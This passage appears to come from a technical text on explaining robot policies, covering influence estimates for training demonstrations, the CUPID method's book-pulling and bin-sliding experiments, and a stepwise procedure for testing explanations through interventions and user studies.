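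In one example, four demonstrations contain the steering values 1, 1, 1 and 5, and regression learns their mean, 2. For the last demonstration, ∇f = 1, H = 2 and ∇ℓ = −6, so the estimated change from removing it is −0.75 and the predicted new value is 1.25. The true value after retraining without it is 1. The estimated change has the right sign but is too small, because it extrapolates from a very small change in the demonstration's weight.

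*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), the method from the previous section for diagnosing failures after deployment, applies this idea to whole rollouts. It first estimates how much each demonstration raised or lowered the probability of every action in a rollout. It then adds up each demonstration's influences within a rollout, multiplies the sum by +1 for a success or −1 for a failure, and averages over rollouts. A demonstration that raised the probability of the actions in three failures and one success by equal amounts gets a negative score, which marks it as harmful.

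CUPID was tested on diffusion policies trained by imitation. In one real-robot task, the robot had to pull out a book horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background, and against that background the policy often pulled horizontally even when this made the upper book fall. CUPID identified the misleading demonstrations, and retraining without them raised success from 11 to 21 of 25 rollouts (44% to 84%).

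In another task, most demonstrations slid a bin under a shelf, and the rest picked it up and placed it there. After Agia and colleagues secretly changed how the weight was distributed in the bin, sliding failed every time. Retraining on the demonstrations that CUPID selected raised the success rate from 0% to 84–88%. Human judgements of quality would not have been enough to choose the demonstrations, since even a well-executed slide was harmful to train on under these conditions.

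Retraining is a strong test, but it shows only that the removed demonstrations mattered as a group, not that the highest-ranked one caused a particular accident. The scores also ignore interactions between demonstrations, and computing them for a full dataset takes about as much compute as training the policy. In simulation, rankings became stable after 25 to 100 rollouts. Influence is harder to define in online reinforcement learning because removing an early rollout would also have changed the later ones.

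A list of demonstrations is useful to an investigator only once someone works out what they have in common, such as a white background. If a policy replays memorised movements, it may be simpler to start by finding the demonstration it copied.

### Judging an explanation

The same procedure can test any of these explanations. For example, a delivery robot stops in a corridor, and the explanation is that it stopped for a person in the doorway.

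1. **Make a prediction.** Without the person, the robot should drive on. Without the trolley beside the person, it should still stop.
2. **Intervene.** The tester recreates the scene, removes the person and reruns the policy with the same starting noises. If the robot stops in 18 of 20 runs with the person and in 4 of 20 without, the explanation has passed its first test.
3. **Compare with a baseline.** Removing the trolley shows whether any missing object would have had the same effect. If the robot stops in 17 of 20 runs without it, the person was the more important cause. If it stops in only 4, the explanation is incomplete, or the robot may be reacting to any change in the scene.
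4. **Measure whether people improve.** Some participants receive the explanation, some receive none, and some receive one taken from a different rollout. All of them then do the task for which the explanation is intended.

Probes and internal features can supply further hypotheses for the first step, but they need the same interventions.

A test that asks people to predict the robot's next action should include plenty of scenes in which the policy does something unexpected. If the robot behaves sensibly in 90% of scenes, participants can score 90% by assuming that it always will. For testers and investigators, researchers can plant a known fault, as Olson and colleagues did by hiding the ship, and count how many people find it.
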